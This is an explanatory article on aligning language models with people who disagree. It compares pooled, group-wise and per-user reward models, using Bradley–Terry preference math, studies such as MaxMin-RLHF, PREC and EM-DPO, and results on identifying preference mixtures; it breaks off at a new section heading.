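# Group-wise or Individual Reward Models: How to Align AI with People Who Disagree

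## What a reward model is, and why disagreement matters to it

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt by estimating how much people will prefer it to other responses. AI developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, and preference training covers what nobody can check that way, such as style, tone and the handling of questions on which people differ.

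Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, where an engineer can state the goal (use as little energy as possible, say) and anyone can measure whether the system met it. Language has no such measure. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe how developers used the combined judgements of many crowdworkers instead. They point out that the idea of reward as a single well-defined goal is hard to reconcile with reducing many people's desires to one function.

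Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI for people with different values, instead of for one averaged set of values. Two of its main proposals are to fit a separate reward model for each of a few groups and to fit one for each person. The choice between them depends largely on how people differ and how the ordinary procedure handles those differences.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the comparison: a record of one person preferring one response to another for the same prompt. To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

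P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make people's actual choices probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and training minimizes the sum of these penalties. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred response scores far higher, and it grows as the rejected response scores further above the preferred one. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs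 a number, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged.

The formula has no term for the annotator (the person giving the judgement), so the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences a choice but is not given to the reward model "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is one of its main cases.

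### Sixty against forty

Suppose that for some prompt 60% of people always prefer response A and 40% always prefer response B. Developers fit a pooled reward model, which is a single model trained on everyone's comparisons. Since 60% of the comparisons favour A, the best fit has a gap between the rewards of A and B such that σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

This gap is small, and it is the same gap the formula would give if every person were nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten. The formula treats the frequency of choosing A as a measure of how strongly people prefer it, but everyone in this population has a firm preference, so the frequency only shows how many of them prefer A.

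A language model that simply maximizes reward then gives A to everyone, including the 40% who never wanted it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a theorem in which all the probability goes to the top-scoring response, however small its lead. In practice, developers penalize the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the effect of this penalty for two responses. The final probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it and β is the weight of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, if A and B start out equally likely, a 60/40 split in the population becomes roughly 98/2 in the output, and an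 80/20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001. The output in this example would match the population only at β = 1.

The starting model matters too. If it produced B 99 times in 100, the same reward and penalty would raise A only to about 37%. If the starting model never produces a response, no amount of reward can make the trained model produce it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme, in which the minority's opinion disappears, "preference collapse". The formula from Slocum and colleagues also covers direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

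Given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to an alternative drawn at random. With more than two responses, this can produce a different winner from majority rule. If 55% of people rank three responses A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A, then A beats each rival with 55% of the votes, so its average is 55%. C gets 45% against A and 100% against B, an average of 72.5%, so it ranks first although most people prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that bland options do well under Borda. They also note that many developers first replace each split vote with its majority verdict, in which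 case A would win.

Neither rule accounts for how much a response matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes it from the assistant's answers. The majority gets a slightly more relevant answer, but poorer students lose information they needed to see how they could afford college.

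### Three shapes a population can have

Whether the 40% have been wronged depends on why they chose B. Much technical work treats such choices as errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise makes up about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and 48% of those in SHP, which draws on Reddit votes. Its estimates for two other datasets are below 4%. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters for HH-RLHF and add that much of it is thought to be random. That may be true, but the public version of HH-RLHF does not link comparisons to the people who made them, so nobody can use it to tell a careless annotator from a consistent one with unusual views.

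At least three different populations produce the same 60/40 result.

One possibility is that people fall into a few separate groups. Sixty percent clearly want A, forty percent clearly want B, and hardly anyone is in between. This favours group-wise reward models, each fitted to the comparisons of one group. Two models would serve everybody here, whereas a model for each person would have to be fitted to that person's few comparisons, which would mostly repeat what the rest of the group had already shown. The groups may be demographic (country, age, religion) or latent, meaning that developers infer them from how people answer. They usually do this with a mixture model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of K groups.

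In a continuous spread, the strength of people's preference for A over B follows something like a bell curve, centred a little to A's side, with 60% of people above zero and many close to it. Developers can still cut this population in two, but people just either side of the cut are more like each other than like those at the far end of their own group. Cutting a bell curve at its middle and giving each half its own average accounts for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. If people differ in ten independent and equally important ways, a cut along one of them accounts for about 6% of the total. The rest is within-group variance, meaning differences that remain once a person's group is known. This favours per-user reward models, which have parameters, or a written description, specific to one person. These models can still fail, because someone has to estimate those parameters from whatever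 feedback the person gives.

The remaining possibility is that people broadly agree but their choices are noisy. Everyone has the same slight preference for A, and the choices of B come from haste, mood or the order of the responses on the screen. A pooled model is then the right one, and splitting the data only gives each model less to train on.

This last picture has a long history. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when interviewers came back months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this finding in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that some preferences are real and stable, and they think disagreement is mostly random error where the criterion is clear and people already have a view, as when one response is plainly better written. But when they removed the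 most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by about 13 points out of 100. Purely random error would have mostly cancelled out, so a model trained on pooled ratings can learn a bias along with the noise. They also warn about annotators who consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean comforting. These annotators would look like two groups with different values, when the question may be ambiguous.

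It is easy to confuse one shape of disagreement with another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for per-user models, but its example has preferences that form distinct clusters, with an average that falls in the empty space between them. That example supports group-wise models at least as well as per-user ones.

Asking people more than once makes these shapes of disagreement much easier to tell apart. If everyone picks A at random six times in ten, a person asked the same question twice will give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). People with firm preferences will nearly always give the same answer. Distinguishing groups from a spread requires answers to different prompts, which show whether the people who chose A on one prompt also choose alike on others. In theoretical work on simple linear models, Halpern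 and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, while two per person can, under mild conditions, reveal the whole distribution of types.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

That calls for data that record who made each judgement, and most of the evidence comes from two datasets that do.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. Participants filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted AI to behave. They were then asked to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on a topic related to their values, and two on a topic that was controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each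 answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The study, run in late 2023, collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 ratings, which researchers can convert into comparisons between answers. The sample is varied by the standards of the field, but it leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

PRISM gives some reason to doubt that preferences follow the same pattern on every question. Most people in its survey answered near the top of the scale when asked how important it was for AI to be factual, fluent or helpful, but answers on whether AI should reflect their own values formed almost a bell curve around the middle. No model was the first choice of the US sample more than 45% of the time, although each person chose among four at most.

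Community Alignment is a larger dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and published it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with a separate survey of 15,000 people. The dataset's annotators chose their favourite of four responses and explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
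|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | 10 or more, for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

PRISM and Community Alignment also differ in how their responses were generated. PRISM's came from models answering independently, and Zhang and colleagues found them too similar to reveal some large differences in values. When they used PRISM's responses to train models towards, for example, more traditional or more secular answers, the trained models beat the originals little more often than chance. When they instead prompted a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, and trained on those, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. They used the same technique to build Community Alignment. So a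 lack of visible disagreement in PRISM may only mean that the responses gave people little to disagree about. Community Alignment may show more disagreement than ordinary use would, because its responses were designed to differ.

### The positions

Defenders of a pooled reward model can argue that feedback from a wide enough range of people captures most of the possible gain. They can cite *PRISM-X*, in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and found that tuning a model to each of them did only marginally better than tuning it on everyone's data together. Defenders of group-wise models hold that people disagree mainly as members of a few groups, so developers should sort annotators by demographics or by their pattern of answers and fit a reward model to each group. Defenders of per-user models hold that every person has their own reward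 function, and that a group's average can misrepresent its members just as a population's average does. A compromise is to have everyone share a small set of reward components and estimate only each person's weights on them, since hardly anyone gives enough feedback to fit a whole model. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the practical form of personalization.

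## The case for one reward model per group

Most people who judge AI responses judge very few of them. The median participant in PRISM made 19 comparisons, far too few to fit a reward model for that person alone. All the participants together made 27,172, so if developers divided them into five equal groups, each group's model would have about 5,400 comparisons to learn from. Pooling also reduces the effect of careless answers, because the other members' comparisons outweigh one member's mistakes. A model fitted to that member alone would have little other data to correct them.

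A developer can also feasibly test a handful of models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this argument about robots in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, using powered leg exoskeletons as their example. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for exoskeletons intended for medical use. A manufacturer could do all this for three or five ways of walking, but hardly for a separate controller for every customer. A conference abstract of the same work, *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, describes fully individual controllers as "difficult to validate, costly to scale, and unreliable" when feedback is sparse and noisy.

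A pooled reward model also fits a minority worse than the majority when their preferences differ. Its best prediction for any comparison is the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose a minority that supplies 20% of the data picks response A 90% of the time, and the majority picks it 30% of the time. The pooled model predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is 12 points off for the majority and 48 points off for the minority. With two groups, the error for each is the distance between their preferences multiplied by the other group's share of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) extend this reasoning in *MaxMin-RLHF* to the language model trained on the reward model. They prove a lower bound on how far that model falls short for a group, which rises as the group gets smaller or its tastes more distinctive, and call this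 an impossibility result for training with a single reward. Giving each group its own reward model avoids the averaging because each model is fitted only to that group's comparisons.

The case for one reward model per group can hold even if people don't fall into distinct types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend groups as an approximation, like those that psychologists, economists and designers of recommender systems routinely use, because a few types are easier to interpret and take less data to find.

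### How MaxMin-RLHF finds groups and serves the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. The developer chooses only the number of groups, K, and starts with K reward models. The algorithm then alternates between two operations.

The algorithm first assigns each person to the reward model that makes their actual choices most probable, multiplying the probabilities across all of their comparisons. If someone made three comparisons and model 1 gives their choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If model 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so the person goes to model 1. The algorithm then refits each model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty, using only the comparisons of the people assigned to it. After refitting, a few people's choices are more probable under a different model, so those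 people move, and the two steps repeat until the assignments settle. This is a "hard" version of expectation–maximization (EM), in which each person belongs wholly to one group.

What comes out is K reward models, but Chakraborty and colleagues want a single language model for everybody. They borrow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off member fares, and choose the language model π that achieves

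max over π of [ min over groups u of E(r_u) − β · KL(π, starting model) ]

where E(r_u) is the average reward that group u's model gives to π's responses, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In training, the language model answers a batch of prompts, every group's reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm picks out the group with the lowest average. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. When another group falls to the bottom, the adjustments switch to that one.

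Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this with GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to write film reviews. They simulated a majority of 80% that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% that preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The test was easy because each simulated group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so a single review could please both.

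Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following different instructions for different groups, and the researchers built three populations of two groups each. With 60 simulated users to learn from, the algorithm had put every user in the right group after four rounds. For one of the populations they also measured what happens to a pooled reward model as one group comes to outnumber the other. The figures are held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in fitting that a model orders correctly:

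| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the pooled model predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance, and with larger majorities it did worse than chance.

GPT-4 also judged the finished language models, comparing their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu model. Averaged over the three populations, MaxMin-RLHF won about 57% of the time by either group's standards. Its reward models came from an even mix of the two groups, so the closer comparison is with the pooled model trained on an even mix, which won 55% and 53%. The gain is one or two points for one group and about four for the other, which is weak evidence because there were only 50 prompts and GPT-4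 had also played the annotators. A pooled model trained on a ten-to-one mix won 55% by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF beat that by twelve points for the minority, but the two methods used different mixes of data.

The evidence from human annotators is even weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 workers, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, into two groups and fitted a reward model to each. The two models ordered 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out comparisons correctly, against 52.1% for a pooled model. All three figures are so close to the 50% expected from guessing that the differences mean little. Whether real users form clusters at all is a separate question.

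### Very small minorities

The quality of a group's reward model is limited by the group's data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, and found that MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority near parity with the majority only when the minority's share reached roughly 20%. This weakens the method's main attraction, which is what it offers to minorities. Small groups are at a disadvantage because the bound on a fitted model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, so the error bound for its model is about ten times the bound for a model fitted to the whole dataset.

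Mukherjee and colleagues keep the aim of raising the worst-off group's reward, but let the groups share most of the reward model. A frozen language model turns each prompt x and response y into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y). The reward for group u is

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B w_u⟩

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The matrix B describes a small number of traits that people may value in a response, and everyone's comparisons help to fit it. Only the weights w_u belong to the group. A small minority then has to supply enough data to set a few weights, when a separate model would have hundreds or more.

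They tested this on three tasks: film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue (one message and one reply). In the film reviews, the majority now wanted brevity, and the minority wanted positive tone (70%) and brevity (30%). In the maths task, the majority cared mostly about short answers and the minority mostly about long Socratic explanations, and both gave correctness a weight of 20%. The table shows how well the final language model satisfied the minority in these two tasks.

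| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a model trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on the reviews and about 0.415 on the maths. Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. On the maths problems, separate models did better than sharing once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared traits had become a constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the two groups a common preference, for brevity in the reviews and correctness in the maths, which their method exploits. A small minority that shares no tastes with the majority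 would gain much less.

They also account for the comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group, which MaxMin-RLHF did not. The algorithm identifies this group from estimated rewards. In their analysis, the number of comparisons that guarantees the right answer grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group is separated from the next one, so halving Δ multiplies that number by sixteen.

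### Thirty users and a walking robot

Kim and colleagues' method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), goes further than MaxMin-RLHF by giving every group its own policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its movements. A user watches short stretches of movement and labels each one good or bad. The developer sets the number of groups and can choose fewer where regulation is strict.

PREC first trains a network, without labels, on everyone's recorded movements to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. This gives all the groups a common description of movement that is unaffected by labelling errors. PREC then uses this description to fit one small reward model per group, alternating between assigning users to groups and refitting the models, much as MaxMin-RLHF does.

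When a group has only two or three members, its model can fit their mistakes, which then causes errors in the next round of assignments. PREC therefore refits the models differently, giving each user a weight of 1 in their own group and 0.05 in all the others. Kim and colleagues call this "leaky" EM. In one of their simulated robots, the leak raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.364 to 0.481, on a scale from 0 to 1.

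The 30 users in these experiments were scripts. Each had a set of weights on three qualities of movement, such as steady posture, regular gait and low energy use, and called a movement good if its weighted score passed 0.5. Each gave 50 labels. Kim and colleagues then checked whether PREC had put users with similar weights together. They used the silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation, or how distinct the groups are compared with the spread of users inside each. It runs from −1 to 1. These are averages over four simulated robots:

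| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the three true qualities, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Fit a neural network to each user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

PREC barely beat a method that was given the three true qualities when there were two groups, but was far ahead with five. The methods in the middle rows estimate each user separately before comparing them, and 50 labels are too few to do that well. PREC estimates the groups and their tastes together, so each user's placement depends on a model fitted to many users' labels. This is probably the best experimental support for the pooling argument among these studies.

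With three or five groups, PREC's policies satisfied users more than a single shared policy or individually fitted ones did. This held for the average user, the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalizes inequality. The advantage largely persisted when Kim and colleagues corrupted 16% and then 28% of the labels. They used at most 100 labels per user in this comparison, and acknowledge that individual models can be worthwhile when data are abundant.

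The scripted users were also simple. Each was described by three weights that add up to 1, so they could differ in only two independent ways, and five groups can cover that range fairly well. Real people's tastes in conversation may vary in many more ways, in which case five groups would cover much less of the variation.

### Opposite tastes that look like indifference

All these methods presuppose that the data contain enough information to find the groups. Sometimes they don't. Take two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes, so that whenever the first group's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by t, the second group's falls short by t. A person drawn at random then prefers A with probability

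½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). This is true for every pair of responses and for any t, however large. A population split between two passionate camps produces the same anonymous comparisons as one in which nobody cares at all. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that if each person gives a single comparison, even an infinite number of people cannot always reveal how tastes are distributed.

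In theory, an exactly even split between exact opposites is a rare exception. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two groups and at least five items, anonymous comparisons determine both groups' scores, except in a set of cases with zero volume. But that result assumes unlimited data, and in practice a nearly even split is almost as bad as an exactly even one. If the split is 51 to 49 and t is 3, A wins 50.9% of the time. Distinguishing this from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 12,000 comparisons of that one pair, and prompts in real datasets rarely have more than a few dozen judgements each.

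The problem grows with the number of groups, and it also affects rankings of more than two responses. Researchers often model these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. It works like drawing balls from a bag without putting them back. Each response has one ball with weight e^r, where r is the response's reward, and each draw picks one of the remaining balls with probability proportional to its weight. The order in which the balls are drawn is the ranking. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models, each of the k groups has its own weights.

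A mixture is identifiable if no other mixture gives the same distribution of rankings. If it is not identifiable, different accounts of the population fit equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models over m alternatives is not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four alternatives, and five groups need at least ten. Four alternatives are enough for two groups, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2k alternatives are enough for k groups when k is larger.

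Their proof constructs the rival mixtures. They give one alternative its own weight and all the others equal weights, so the probability of a ranking depends only on that alternative's position. With m = 2k − 1 alternatives, there are 2k − 1 possible positions, so each possible group can be described by a list of 2k − 1 probabilities. Any 2k such lists are linearly dependent, which means that some combination with positive and negative coefficients adds up to zero. Zhao and colleagues show that k of the coefficients are positive and k are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation leaves two mixtures of k groups each, which have no group in common but assign the same probability to every ranking.

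In 2008 two statisticians fitted four voting blocs to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates. Identifying four blocs uniquely would require at least eight candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that, with only five, a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Half of a population ranks four responses A, B, C, D, and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a rival population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Now suppose that each person ranks only three of the responses:

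| Responses shown | True population | Rival population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | half ABC, half BAC | half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | half ABD, half BAD | half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | half ACD, half ADC | half ADC, half ACD |
| B, C, D | half BCD, half BDC | half BDC, half BCD |

The two columns match in every row, and they would also match for any pair. Everyone prefers A and B to C and D. The difference is whether the people who put A above B are the same people who put C above D. If A and B are formal and casual versions of a good answer, and C and D are long and short versions of a poor one, then the groups depend on whether people who prefer formality also prefer length. We can't learn that from people who each see only three responses, once.

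### Linked comparisons, longer rankings and choices among three

In Li and colleagues' example, someone who answered both "A or B?" and "C or D?" would supply the missing information, as long as the dataset linked both answers to that person. This is the simplest reply to the objection, and MaxMin-RLHF already relies on such links when it multiplies probabilities across each person's comparisons.

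Linked comparisons can identify a person's group even when the two groups' preferences are exact opposites. Suppose the groups' reward models are known and the reward gaps between responses are typically 1, so that people choose in line with their group 73% of the time. Each choice then multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, toward one group or the other. One comparison leaves much doubt, but with PRISM's median of 19, about 14 would point to the right group and 5 to the wrong one, which gives odds of e⁹, or roughly 8,000 to 1. In practice, the odds would be lower because developers have to learn the reward models from the same data.

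Chidambaram and colleagues object that linked comparisons require a lot of data from each person, because the number of varied comparisons needed to learn one person's whole reward function grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. A group-wise method needs fewer, since each person only has to give enough answers to be placed in a group. Halpern and colleagues found that, for simple linear models, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the distribution of types. The objection therefore favours group-wise over individual reward models, provided that the dataset records who made each judgement.

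Longer rankings are another solution. Zhao and colleagues showed that when people rank m alternatives, with m at least six, the exceptions are negligible, in the zero-volume sense, if there are at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. The outer brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of eight alternatives would therefore allow up to six groups, and rankings of ten would allow up to 24. However, few people will carefully rank ten chatbot answers.

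Li and colleagues' method, MoPLEx, therefore lengthens the rankings by having a language model write extra responses to each prompt. The algorithm adds these, unranked, below the responses that people have ordered. Li and colleagues prove that a mixture of k groups becomes identifiable once each ranking includes at least k extra responses with distinct scores. Nobody has judged the extra responses, so this result depends on the assumption that every group would put them last. In a check with fitted ranking models, about 81% of them scored below the existing responses.

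Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on a dataset in which each set of four responses is ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a group. MoPLEx matched 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, while MaxMin-RLHF matched 27.2%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. This result is compatible with the perfect grouping that Chakraborty and colleagues reported, because MaxMin-RLHF was designed to combine many comparisons from one person, whereas Li and colleagues assign each ranking to a group separately.

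The same test suggests that the models can still predict well with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives, even though the theorem then rules out a guarantee that the groups found are the true ones. The test used four groups, which would need eight alternatives, but each ranking had only four. Without the artificial responses, MoPLEx still ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.0% with them and 60.6% for MaxMin-RLHF.

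Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to change the question by showing people three responses and asking for the best. In the 50/50 example, suppose M is a compromise between A and B, and one group gives A, M and B rewards of 2, 0 and −2 while the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. Each group picks M about 12% of the time, and A and B get about 44% each overall. If everyone were indifferent, each response would get 33%. M's low share shows that there are two groups, even if each person answers only once.

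The general result is a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues about choices among three or more options. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that a person's tastes are the weights they give those features. The responses must vary enough in their features, people's weights must be independent of which responses they see, and the distribution of weights must not have extremely heavy tails. Given enough people, one anonymous choice per person then determines the whole distribution of tastes. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which rules out finding even two groups from three alternatives, because that theorem concerns one fixed list in which each alternative's score can vary independently. In Fox's setting, the same weights apply to choices from many different lists, and each list adds information about them.

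In practice the gain was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. When users chose between two options, their algorithm predicted the preferences of the two opposed groups with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%. A version given the true group labels and plenty of data reached about 76%. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, but the data in these experiments fell far short of doing so.

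### One model for users of unknown type

That experiment used EM-DPO, which combines expectation–maximization with direct preference optimization (DPO) to train one language model per group. DPO needs no separate reward model. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO allows partial membership in a group. If the algorithm estimates from a person's choices that they have a 70% probability of belonging to group 1, it gives their comparisons a weight of 0.7 when training group 1's model and divides the remaining 0.3 among the other groups' models.

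A new user arrives with no history, however, and the developer has no way to tell which of these models to give them. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train one more model for users of unknown type, and choose it by min–max regret. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best model minus the reward it gets from the shared one:

R_k(π) = E(r_k under π_k*) − E(r_k under π)

Here π_k* is the model trained for group k and π is the shared model. The rule picks the π whose largest regret is as small as possible, again with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

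The regret rule can choose a different model from the MaxMin rule. Suppose the highest possible reward is 3 for group 1 and 8 for group 2. Model X gives the groups 2 and 6, and model Y gives them 3 and 3. The MaxMin rule picks Y because its lowest reward is 3 instead of 2. But under Y, group 2 gets 5 points less than it would from its own best model, while group 1 gets only 1 point more than under X. The largest regret is 2 under X and 5 under Y, so the regret rule picks X.

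Adding ten to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but under the MaxMin rule it could keep that group from ever counting as the worst off. Regret also avoids this problem because it is the difference between two rewards on the same group's scale, and the ten cancels out.

To find the shared model, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all groups and trains for a few batches. It then measures each group's regret, gives more weight to the groups with the most regret, and trains again. Chidambaram and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose answers followed opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The shared model's largest regret for any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an even mixture of the group models. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, respectively.

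In the polling experiment, separate models hardly improved predictions of people's choices. The best EM-DPO model for each country averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels. The regret figures are for groups that EM-DPO inferred, and how well any worst-off rule protects people depends on how the groups are drawn. A person whose tastes differ from everyone else's in their group can do badly even when every group's regret is zero.

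## The case for one reward model per person

A group's reward model fits the group's average, and a person can differ from that average in many ways at once. Suppose people differ on ten independent matters, such as formality, length and how much background to explain, and 70% are on the majority side of each. Only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) side with the majority on all ten. A separate group for each combination of tastes would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups, which is close to modelling individuals.

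Cristina Gârbacea argues for personal models in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. A model trained on aggregated preferences will suit someone badly in all three respects if they are in the minority on formality, detail and style. People also move between groups. Novices become experts, and the same person wants one kind of answer when idly curious and another when making an important decision. A person's own judgements are more direct evidence of what they want than a group label, which is evidence about people who resemble them in some way. Gârbacea adds that personal models can serve minorities better without serving the majority worse, because the two no longer have to share a model.

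A small experiment shows how much people can disagree within what looks like one group. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, recruited 21 people aged 18 to 39 from one Canadian university. The participants all watched the same 50 scenes of computer-controlled farmers gathering apples in four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether one of the farmers behaved respectfully. Their agreement was 0.336, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Between them they used 12 criteria, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair used the same set.

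Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this, because people seem to have applied different standards with some consistency. Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from one person predicted that person's other labels with 59% accuracy on average, after correcting for the uneven numbers of "respectful" and "disrespectful" scenes. A network trained on 21 times as many labels, from all the participants, reached 48%, no better than guessing. But Blair and colleagues did not fit models to groups of participants, so three or four shared standards might have explained the labels as well as 21 personal ones.

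### A vector for every user

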